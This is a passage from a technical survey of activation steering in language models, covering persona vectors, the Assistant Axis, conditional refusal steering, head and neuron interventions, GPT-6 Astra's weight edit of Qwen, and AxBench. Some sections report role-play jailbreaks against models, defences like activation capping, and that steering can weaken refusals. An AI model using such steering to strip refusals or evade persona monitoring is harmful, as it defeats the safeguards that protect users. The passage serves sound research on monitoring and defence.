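Panickssery and colleagues also concluded that steering does little harm to general knowledge. They tested this with questions from MMLU, a broad exam, cut down to two options each. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and subtracting the hallucination vector reduced this to 0.57. Guessing between two options scores 0.5, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Adding the vector raised the probability to 0.64. Larger steering strengths visibly damaged the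 text, so they restricted the range.

Later researchers kept the averaging but revised most of the other choices, including the token at which to record activations. The 2026 paper *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* compared several tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, using five kinds of concept that included fears, moods and personas. It reports average success rates between 26.6% and 61.3% for four fixed tokens that introduce the model's answer, and 78.2% when the researchers used the model's attention to choose the token. A vector may therefore fail because the researcher recorded activations at the wrong token.

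Steering strength has received more attention. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that Contrastive Activation Addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can have different effects in different contexts. This is the same problem as the overshoot in the two-number example.

### Instructions about format and length

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, asked whether one direction could carry a precise instruction rather than a broad trait. They paired each request with a copy that included an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They recorded the stream at the last token of the prompt, averaged the differences and scaled the result to a vector u of length one. For a token with activation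 x, they then added cu, where

c = z̄ − x·u

and z̄ is the average value of x·u on prompts that contain the instruction. This is the second rule in the earlier table. They selected the layer on separate prompts, checked that the text remained fluent, and did not steer at all if no layer helped.

The steering vectors were tested on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using 163 prompts with instructions about format or language. Without the instruction in the prompt, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%, compared with 60% to 90% when the prompt stated the instruction. Adding steering to a written instruction helped two of the four models.

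A direction averaged over many prompts works poorly for some instructions. For example, one type of instruction requires the answer to end with a particular sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging keeps the general idea of a closing sentence but loses the specific words.

Length suits steering better because it varies continuously. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from requests to be brief and applied it to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, at increasing strengths. Asked for a film plot, the model wrote:

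| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The trend in this example held across 50 prompts. At strength 20, the vector also made the model more likely to obey limits of one to five sentences. The vector doesn't let an engineer ask for exactly 100 words. At strength 40, the plot leaves out most of the story.

Stolfo and colleagues tested how specific each vector is by using the logit lens to see which tokens it makes more likely. The JSON vector raised the probability of an opening brace and the word "json", as expected. The vector for answering in Urdu raised the probability of "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it contains associations with the language as well as the instruction to use it. An engineer who used it to get a recipe in Urdu might get some of those associations too.

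Steering failed more clearly when the instruction was to exclude a word. A vector made from requests to avoid a word raised the probability of that word, presumably because the most obvious difference between the contrasting texts was that only one set mentioned it. Stolfo and colleagues solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. The average difference between two sets of texts includes everything that differs between them, and the researcher's label for the contrast may not describe the largest difference.

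### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the method for character traits. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes the contrasting prompts. The paper mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which reuses the pipeline, describes it as using 20 questions per trait to make the vector, with five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and ten answers for each combination of question and instruction. This produces 1,000 answers of each kind. A judge model then removes any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait.

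Adding a persona vector produced the corresponding trait, which confirms that the direction has a causal effect. The vectors were also useful for monitoring, because activation along the evil direction was already high at the end of prompts that received evil answers. A developer could therefore predict the change before the model began to respond.

Anthropic then tried to repair models that had picked up bad traits from fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Subtracting the persona vector during inference reduced the trait but also lowered the models' MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning, called "preventative steering", worked better. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data no longer pushes the weights towards producing it, and the trait largely disappears when the developer removes the vector afterwards. This method caused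 little or no loss on MMLU and needs no extra computation during inference.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the helpful assistant character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role and another 1,200 from the default assistant. The axis is again a difference in means: the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles that the model played fully.

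A principal component analysis by Lu and colleagues also supports this direction. The analysis finds the direction along which the roles vary most, without using a label for which character is the assistant. At the middle layer of each model, that direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. Steering also changed behaviour as expected. Qwen normally gives its real name even when a prompt tells it to be a debugger, but when steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

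Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The activations stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The paper calls this persona drift, though the term may overstate how much the movement carries over from one turn to the next. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. The model's position seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, which itself depends on the earlier conversation.

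To limit drift, they set a minimum value τ for the position along the axis. With v as the axis, scaled to length one, they change each activation h as follows:

h ← h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

If h·v is already above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to raise h·v to τ. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, and it is the third rule in the table of two-number examples. They had to apply it at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

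The test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the reduction applies to rates in that range, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

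The axis measures distance from the assistant, which is related to harm but distinct from it. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as a model playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap on this axis therefore also restrains some harmless characters, which people using the model to write fiction might notice.

### Steering only when a condition holds

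A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones if the software adds it every time. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, addressed this with a second vector. The behaviour vector v changes what the model does, as before. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, and the software compares it with the model's activation to decide whether to steer:

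h ← h + αv if s(h, c) > θ, and otherwise h stays the same

Here s(h, c) is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, and θ is a threshold. In some layers the inequality is reversed. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the software checked the condition at layer 7 and steered when the similarity was below 0.048. Once the condition holds, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

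Lee and colleagues computed both vectors with principal component analysis rather than a difference in means. For the condition, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with ordinary requests from a public dataset called Alpaca. A search over layers and thresholds found the combination that best separated the two. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. They report these refusal rates for three of them:

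| Model | Harmful prompts, before → after | Harmless prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. Conditional steering thus brought weakly guarded models up to the level of this model, which Meta had trained for safety. Lee and colleagues also confirmed that steering can weaken a model's refusals.

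The harmless prompts were easy to recognise, however; one asks for two countries that use the euro. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process or the history of poison gas, would be a harder test, and the low refusal rates on Alpaca prompts are weak evidence about such cases. The method struggled when categories were similar. When Lee and colleagues tried to make a model answer only one type of request and refuse all others, this worked better for hate speech, which is unlike most other text, than for legal questions.

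The condition vector in conditional steering is in effect a classifier, and an engineer could connect any classifier to a fixed refusal message instead of steering. Because the model has already computed the activations that the condition vector reads, the check takes only a few thousand operations. The condition can also trigger behaviour that a fixed message can't provide, such as a more cautious tone. However, Lee and colleagues tested only refusal, for which a classifier with a fixed message might have worked as well.

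### Strengths that vary from token to token

Choosing a steering strength remains difficult. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the answer is coherent, addresses the prompt and includes the intended concept. It found that success by this standard was brittle and varied with the model, prompt, concept, strength and steering method. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the strength of a difference in means affects the probability of the concept and the quality of the model's predictions, so that engineers could reason about the trade-off instead of relying on trial and error. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes oversteering to fixed settings and adjusts the strength at every step of the answer.

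Heyman and Vandeputte, at Nokia Bell Labs, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took an answer that a model had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and ran the model over it twice, once with the instruction in the context and once without. The difference between the two activations at a token is the instruction's effect on that token. The effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, unlike steering that adds the same vector at every token.

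They therefore trained a small function to set the strength for each token. If a is the token's activation before steering, the software adds

α · max(0, w·a + b) · z

where z is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. Training chooses z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those that the instruction produces. The extra cost is one dot product per token for each steered layer.

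Heyman and Vandeputte compared several versions on the three main persona traits. They adjusted α until a judge model rated the coherence of the answers at 80 out of 100 and then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
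| Trained vector, token-specific strength, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained vectors, token-specific strength, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Token-specific strengths helped in every model when Heyman and Vandeputte steered one layer. In the two Llama models, however, most of the improvement over the difference in means came from training the vector. When they steered all layers, token-specific strengths made almost no difference at this level of coherence.

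The result was different for format instructions. On Stolfo and colleagues' task with Phi-3, applying a trained vector at one layer with constant strength gave 11.6% compliance, no better than the 11.9% without steering. Varying the strength by token raised compliance to 62.8%, compared with 29.0% for Stolfo and colleagues' own method. This is probably because following a format depends on what the model does at particular tokens. For example, a model that must put its answer in quotation marks needs to write one at the start and one at the end, and none in between.

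The 62.8% came from a version that Heyman and Vandeputte trained only to make compliant answers more likely. When they instead trained it to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes, compliance fell to 29.3%. This second kind of training made hardly any progress for several types of instruction, which suggests that the effect of those instructions doesn't lie along a single direction, even though one direction was enough to produce much of the behaviour overall.

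They measured this gap for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's own effect, so an unsteered model scores 1 and a perfect imitation scores 0. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the score rose above 1, meaning that steering had moved the activations further from the prompted ones, even though it made the model more sycophantic. The score fell below 1 only in later layers, after the model had processed the addition. Token-specific steering at all layers came much closer to the prompted activations. From layer 10 onwards, it matched them better than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

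## Experiments that act on identified heads, neurons, features and circuits

Researchers who have located the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour can try more precise interventions than adding a difference in means, such as switching off one head or amplifying one neuron. Locating those parts takes many experiments, so it is worthwhile only if it gives an engineer more control than a direction computed from example texts, or the same control with fewer side effects. Li and colleagues' work on truthfulness gave some reason to expect such a benefit, since steering 48 selected heads worked better than steering all of them.

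### How GPT-2 chooses the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. On average, the model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name, which makes it about 35 times as likely. They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together, the heads detect which name occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other one:

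| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to mark the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) | 4 | Pass the mark to the last word, so that later heads attend less to "John" |
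| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little normally, but copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Kevin Wang's team found the heads with a form of activation patching called path patching, working backwards from the answer. They ran the model on a second prompt with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then copied one head's output from that run into the original run and held the other heads fixed, so that the change reached the logits without passing through them. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had contributed to the answer. This test identified the name movers. The next round of patching looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Further rounds led back to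 the heads that detect the repeated name. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

They also removed all three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup heads began to copy "Mary" instead. The negative name movers also contribute to this recovery. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that one of them lowers the logits of words that earlier heads have already written into the residual stream. Without the name movers, it has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit of "Mary" by less.

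Compensation of this kind makes the effect of an intervention hard to predict. Suppose that two heads each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4, and that a backup head adds 1.8 whenever at least one of them is missing. Removing either head alone lowers the difference by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 2.2, much more than the 0.4 obtained by adding the separate effects. Amplification is hard to predict for a similar reason. Doubling a name mover's output gives the negative name movers more to suppress, so the answer's logit should rise by less than the extra output contributes directly.

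In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout might still have encouraged GPT-2, which was trained with it, to develop spare heads. However, the connection that Kadu and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small hardly changed when they altered the head before it. An engineer can't tell in advance whether a connection will compensate, so a plan to change several heads needs a test with all of them changed together.

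### Heads that favour memory or context

The two negative name movers, which researchers found on a different task, also matter when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then had it complete the same statement. The model nearly always repeated the falsehood. The heads that opposed this most were the two negative name movers, which lowered the logit of the copied word. Strengthening their attention to that word raised the share of factually correct completions from 4% to 50%.

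Engineers often want a model to follow a supplied document even when it contradicts what the model has memorised. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this conflict with false statements about capital cities, such as that London is the capital of Poland. They measured how much each attention head's output raised the logit of the memorised city or the one in the prompt. Rescaling the value vectors of a single head made a model give the city in the prompt up to 88% of the time.

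Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to eight models in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They used path patching to find "memory heads" and "context heads", then switched off one group to make the model rely on the other. This increased the use of memorised answers by 44.0% and the use of answers from the prompt by 38.5%. But a head that promotes memorised answers to questions about capitals probably affects other tasks too, so a developer would also need to check tasks where the prompt doesn't conflict with the model's memory.

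### Amplifying and clamping SAE features

SAE features are directions rather than physical parts of the model, but they come with labels, so a researcher can look up a concept instead of collecting contrasting texts. There are two common ways to steer with a feature's direction d. Amplifying adds a fixed multiple of d to the stream, as with any steering vector. Clamping holds the feature's activation at a chosen value c:

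x ← x + (c − a)d

Here a is the feature's activation on the current token, so the addition is smaller when the feature is already active, as under the second rule in the earlier two-number example. Both methods add to the original activation x rather than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so they preserve whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Amplifying uses only d while the model runs, because the rest of the SAE, with its hundreds of millions of weights, was needed only to find d.

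Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether such changes are reliable enough to be useful. Anthropic had already shown that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The new study steered 29 of the same model's features, all related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, scores on two tests of general and medical knowledge stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable.

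Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideology reduced it by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, far more than the 3.9% from a feature about immigration itself. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although its label might suggest that it would reduce bias.

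The most useful feature was one for multiple perspectives and balance. Steering with it at a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without making the answers less accurate. Anthropic also ran a small comparison on the immigration and abortion questions and found prompting about as effective and as specific as feature steering, which gives little reason to prefer steering. The tests used multiple-choice questions with only ten samples each, and steering also altered how the model processed the question, which may account for some of the side effects.

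A more general cause is that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but adding the feature's direction may not make the model produce such texts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of the usual way of choosing features, and argues that SAEs steer well if researchers choose the right ones. But simple baselines outperformed SAEs on the benchmark introduced in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

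Output language is an easier target, because software can check the result. In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Zwirner, Hu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a single SAE feature for each language. They ran 1,000 parallel sentences in six languages through the model and looked for features much more active in one language than in the other five. They also used the average gap in activation as the steering strength.

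They then gave the model a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in another language. In each cell below, the first number is the share of 100 answers in the requested language, and the second is the share of all answers that were correct:

| Requested language | Steering | Instruction in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38%, 27% | 36%, 27% | 84%, 60% |
| Spanish | 80%, 44% | 29%, 18% | 95%, 64% |
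| Chinese | 82%, 46% | 20%, 13% | 96%, 55% |

Steering plus an instruction clearly worked best, but the instruction alone was a weak baseline. Zwirner and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and some of its answers ran on into new questions. An instruction-tuned model would probably have followed the prompt more often. They also tried three features per language and reported the best one, which slightly favours steering.

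Prompting worked better than steering on a simpler translation task. Steering put 97% of the translations into German, compared with 100% for a prompt that named the language, but the translations were much worse. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 18.3 with steering and 37.6 with prompting. For Japanese, the scores were 8.2 and 24.1.

This method is closely related to a difference in means. The difference between the average activations for German and for the other languages is roughly a sum with one term for each SAE feature, and Zwirner and colleagues kept only one term. Dropping the other terms might remove unwanted associations, such as those Stolfo and colleagues found in their vector for Urdu. Zwirner and colleagues did not test this, since they compared the feature with prompting and not with the full difference in means from the same sentences.

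### Steering single dimensions

AUSteer acts on individual numbers inside a block. An attention head collects 128 numbers from earlier tokens. Each number multiplies one column of the output matrix, and the head's output is the sum of the scaled columns. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these columns promote different tokens, some useful for a task and some harmful, so steering the whole head strengthens both kinds.

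They illustrated this with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by steering one head in layer 27:

| What they steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| The whole head, by Li and colleagues' method | 71.56% |
| The whole head, by SADI, a newer method | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 alone | 74.53% |

Steering four helpful dimensions together did even better, and adding two harmful ones reduced the accuracy again. However, dimension 84 beat SADI by less than one percentage point. It also stood out among 32 dimensions that Feng and colleagues sampled from the head, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck. In their example, steering dimension 84 raised the probability of "yes" and lowered that of "no". That would also help a model that answers "no" too often, without improving its understanding of the questions.

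AUSteer itself does not pick dimensions by trying them all. It compares the activations on pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each dimension is higher on the good one. The dimensions with the most consistent differences are then scaled in proportion to that consistency:

xᵢ ← xᵢ(1 + γᵢ)

If dimension i is higher on the good answer in 90 of 100 pairs, γᵢ is 0.9 times the overall steering strength, so at a strength of 1 the software multiplies the activation by 1.9. If the dimension is lower on the good answer in 80 of the pairs, γᵢ is −0.8 at the same strength, and the software multiplies the activation by 0.2. Because the change is proportional to the activation, a dimension that is inactive on a token stays inactive.

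Feng and colleagues report that AUSteer outperformed whole-block steering on commonsense reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing, though it changed at most 100 activations. This is evidence that a narrower intervention can work better. The result is less informative about mechanistic understanding, because one can count which activations differ between good and bad answers without knowing what those dimensions compute. AUSteer also needs contrasting examples, as a difference in means does.

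### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

An MLP neuron contains a vector that the model adds to its residual stream, so researchers can steer with that vector without training anything. In their November 2026 experiments on open models, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its vector only to the extent that the current text activates it. An engineer who adds the vector directly applies it whether or not the text would have activated the neuron.

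Finding the right neuron is difficult because Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of them. Shone and Dunlap used three sources of information: the passages that activate a neuron most, automatically written descriptions of those passages, and the output of the Jacobian lens. This lens shows which tokens a vector inside the model makes more likely. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for the later layers, using a matrix J of the rates at which outputs change with activations. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then chose neurons for the desired behaviour.

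Information about outputs matters for the same reason as with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that the automatic description of what activates the "John" neuron discussed earlier does not mention John. Someone who searched only the descriptions would miss the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons' vectors steered about as well as trained tools, such as a direction fitted to examples. The vectors required no labelled data, and an engineer can look at what a vector does before using it. Neurons may compare better with trained tools in steering than in detection because steering requires only a vector with the right effect, whereas a detector has to respond to every relevant text, including texts that activate other neurons.

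*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also supports the idea that researchers can choose neurons by description. It studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one main function, and the strongest activations had the largest effects and were the easiest to describe. Adding a steering vector at a strength normal for the neuron may therefore have more predictable effects than adding it at a strength the model never produces.

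The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, well beyond normal strengths, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus in the case of one neuron.

The first push was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector, and it was reduced only if the reply was incoherent. If the push is perpendicular to the stream, rescaling the sum shrinks the original content to about 62% of its length. Random vectors of that length might also produce strange replies, so the counts alone don't show that these neurons represent personas. The replies were also sensitive to small numerical differences. Under strong pushes, about a third of them changed when only the other requests in the batch changed, although 536 of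 580 clear personas reappeared.

*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) used the Jacobian lens in reverse, starting with tokens related to a concept and deriving a vector that promotes them. On Qwen3-1.7B, this worked well for simple behaviour such as writing in capitals. The method was brittle for behaviour that is hard to describe in a few words, which suggests that choosing neurons by the tokens they promote has a similar limit.

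### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out a steering project of this kind mostly by itself. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed about 0.016% of the model's weights. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, roughly tripled.

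Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes how Astra built the edit:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference in means, scaled to length one, gave a "loop direction" u.
2. In layers 15 and 19, it chose the 64 MLP neurons that wrote the most u on looping text.
3. It changed the fixed vector w of each chosen neuron to w − 6(u·w)u.

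The dot product u·w is the amount of u that the neuron writes per unit of activation. Subtracting w's component along u once would remove it, and subtracting it six times reverses it and makes it five times as large. A neuron that wrote 0.2 of the loop direction now writes −1.0. Each vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

Astra reached these settings by trial and error on practice problems, using a new batch each time:

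| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Remove u from every neuron | 33% |
| Subtract it twice from every neuron | 43% |
| Subtract it three times from every neuron | 48% |
| Use a random direction instead | 12.5% |
| Subtract it six times from the 64 chosen neurons in each layer | 55% |

The random direction did little, so the loop direction produced most of the gain. Choosing particular neurons seems to have added less, and part of the rise from 48% to 55% may be chance because the batches differed. Astra found u in about 15 minutes and spent about eight hours choosing neurons and strengths. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which took about a minute per solution. The program selected eight neurons per layer, and the resulting edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for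 Astra's edit in the same tests.

Takehi and colleagues present the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write network weights, using reasoning to work out what each part computes. They predict that such models will soon optimise weights themselves. Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego, who showed that the edit is a form of steering, consider the result a clever use of established methods.

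In the formula given earlier for this edit, the steering vector v is the loop direction u, and its strength on each token is −6 times the amount of u that the chosen neurons would have written without the edit. The steering therefore depends on context, and the neurons replace the separate condition or strength function used in the earlier experiments. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that these neurons write 40% to 56% more along u in looping reasoning than in reasoning that finishes. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* reports a larger difference, with two to four times as much written inside a loop as elsewhere in the same run, but it measured only four loops.

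The San Diego account also led to improvements. Wang and colleagues kept the direction and trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push, which made the edit more effective. They found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry saw a smaller difference of the same kind. A direction from the model's own loops scored 47.8%, about four points below Astra's.

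Their account fits what Astra did better than the phrase "native weight editing". The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights without tools only in separate experiments on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on 50 batches of text. Still, Astra designed the contrasting texts, picked the layers, ran a random control and tuned the strength in about ten hours, which is notable for an AI model. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites replications in which other frontier models found the same kind of fix.

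The headline figures also overstate the gain in mathematics. Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking mode off, and in that mode the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% with the same token limit, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Leaving thinking mode off would therefore have done about as well as the edit. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out.

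Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary training of an equally small set of weights, which the original experiment had not done. The training data were Qwen's own correct answers from non-thinking mode. Syed selected the weights with the largest gradients, meaning those whose change would most improve the predictions, and trained only those. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 such weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to about 43%, whereas training 1,398 random weights raised it only to 16.3%. Training 139,750 random weights, slightly more than Astra edited, raised the score to 43.4%. The small number of weights in Astra's edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the edit was precise.

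Much of Syed's edit was also a constant steering vector. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add in each layer. The training concentrated on weights that multiply four activations in the first three layers. These activations hardly vary from token to token (one averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07), so changing the weights adds almost the same vector at every token, as a bias term would. To test this, Syed trained only those weights and then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors, one per layer. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8%, the edit 42.7% and the unmodified model 11.5%.

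With the longer limit from the original experiment, however, Astra's context-dependent edit did better than Syed's. The scores below count only answers that finished and were correct:

| Edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
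| Astra's plus Syed's larger one at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's edit leaves the model reasoning at length, so many answers still run out of tokens, but 76.8% of those that finish their reasoning are right. Syed's small edit makes most answers finish early, but only 52.2% of the finished ones are right. Adding Syed's larger edit to Astra's at full strength cut the average to 4,382 tokens but lowered the score to 49.7%. Adding it at half strength kept most of the long reasoning and still ended most of the loops, so the combination scored higher than either edit alone and used about half as many tokens as Astra's.

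## Benchmarks and stress tests of steering

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the behaviours, steering strengths and scoring used to test it. Benchmarks make comparisons fairer by running many methods on the same tasks. Stress tests take a steering vector that seems to work and check whether it fails on some inputs, whether it harms the model's other behaviour, and whether something else explains its success.

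### AxBench and the strength of prompting

Before the large benchmarks, *Towards Unifying Interpretability* (2024) reported that interventions based on interpretability methods worked inconsistently across models and often made the text less coherent, and that prompting steered better. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale with AxBench. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, on 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels.

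In each test the model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work an unrelated concept into its answer, for example by bringing baseball into a poem. A judge model then gives three scores of 0, 1 or 2: C for including the concept, I for following the instruction and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, so is S. An unsteered model usually scores 0 because it has no reason to mention the concept, and a model that raves about baseball and forgets the poem scores 0 as well. An answer with C = 2, I = 1 and F = 1 scores 1.2. These are the average scores for the main methods:

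| Method | Overall score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit of the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

On AxBench, the difference in means reached about a quarter of the score for prompting. This looks much worse than the results for refusal, sycophancy or personas, but AxBench is also a harder test. It uses narrow topics instead of broad traits, and the model must do another task at the same time, such as writing a poem. A vector strong enough to force baseball into every answer can easily stop the model from writing the poem.

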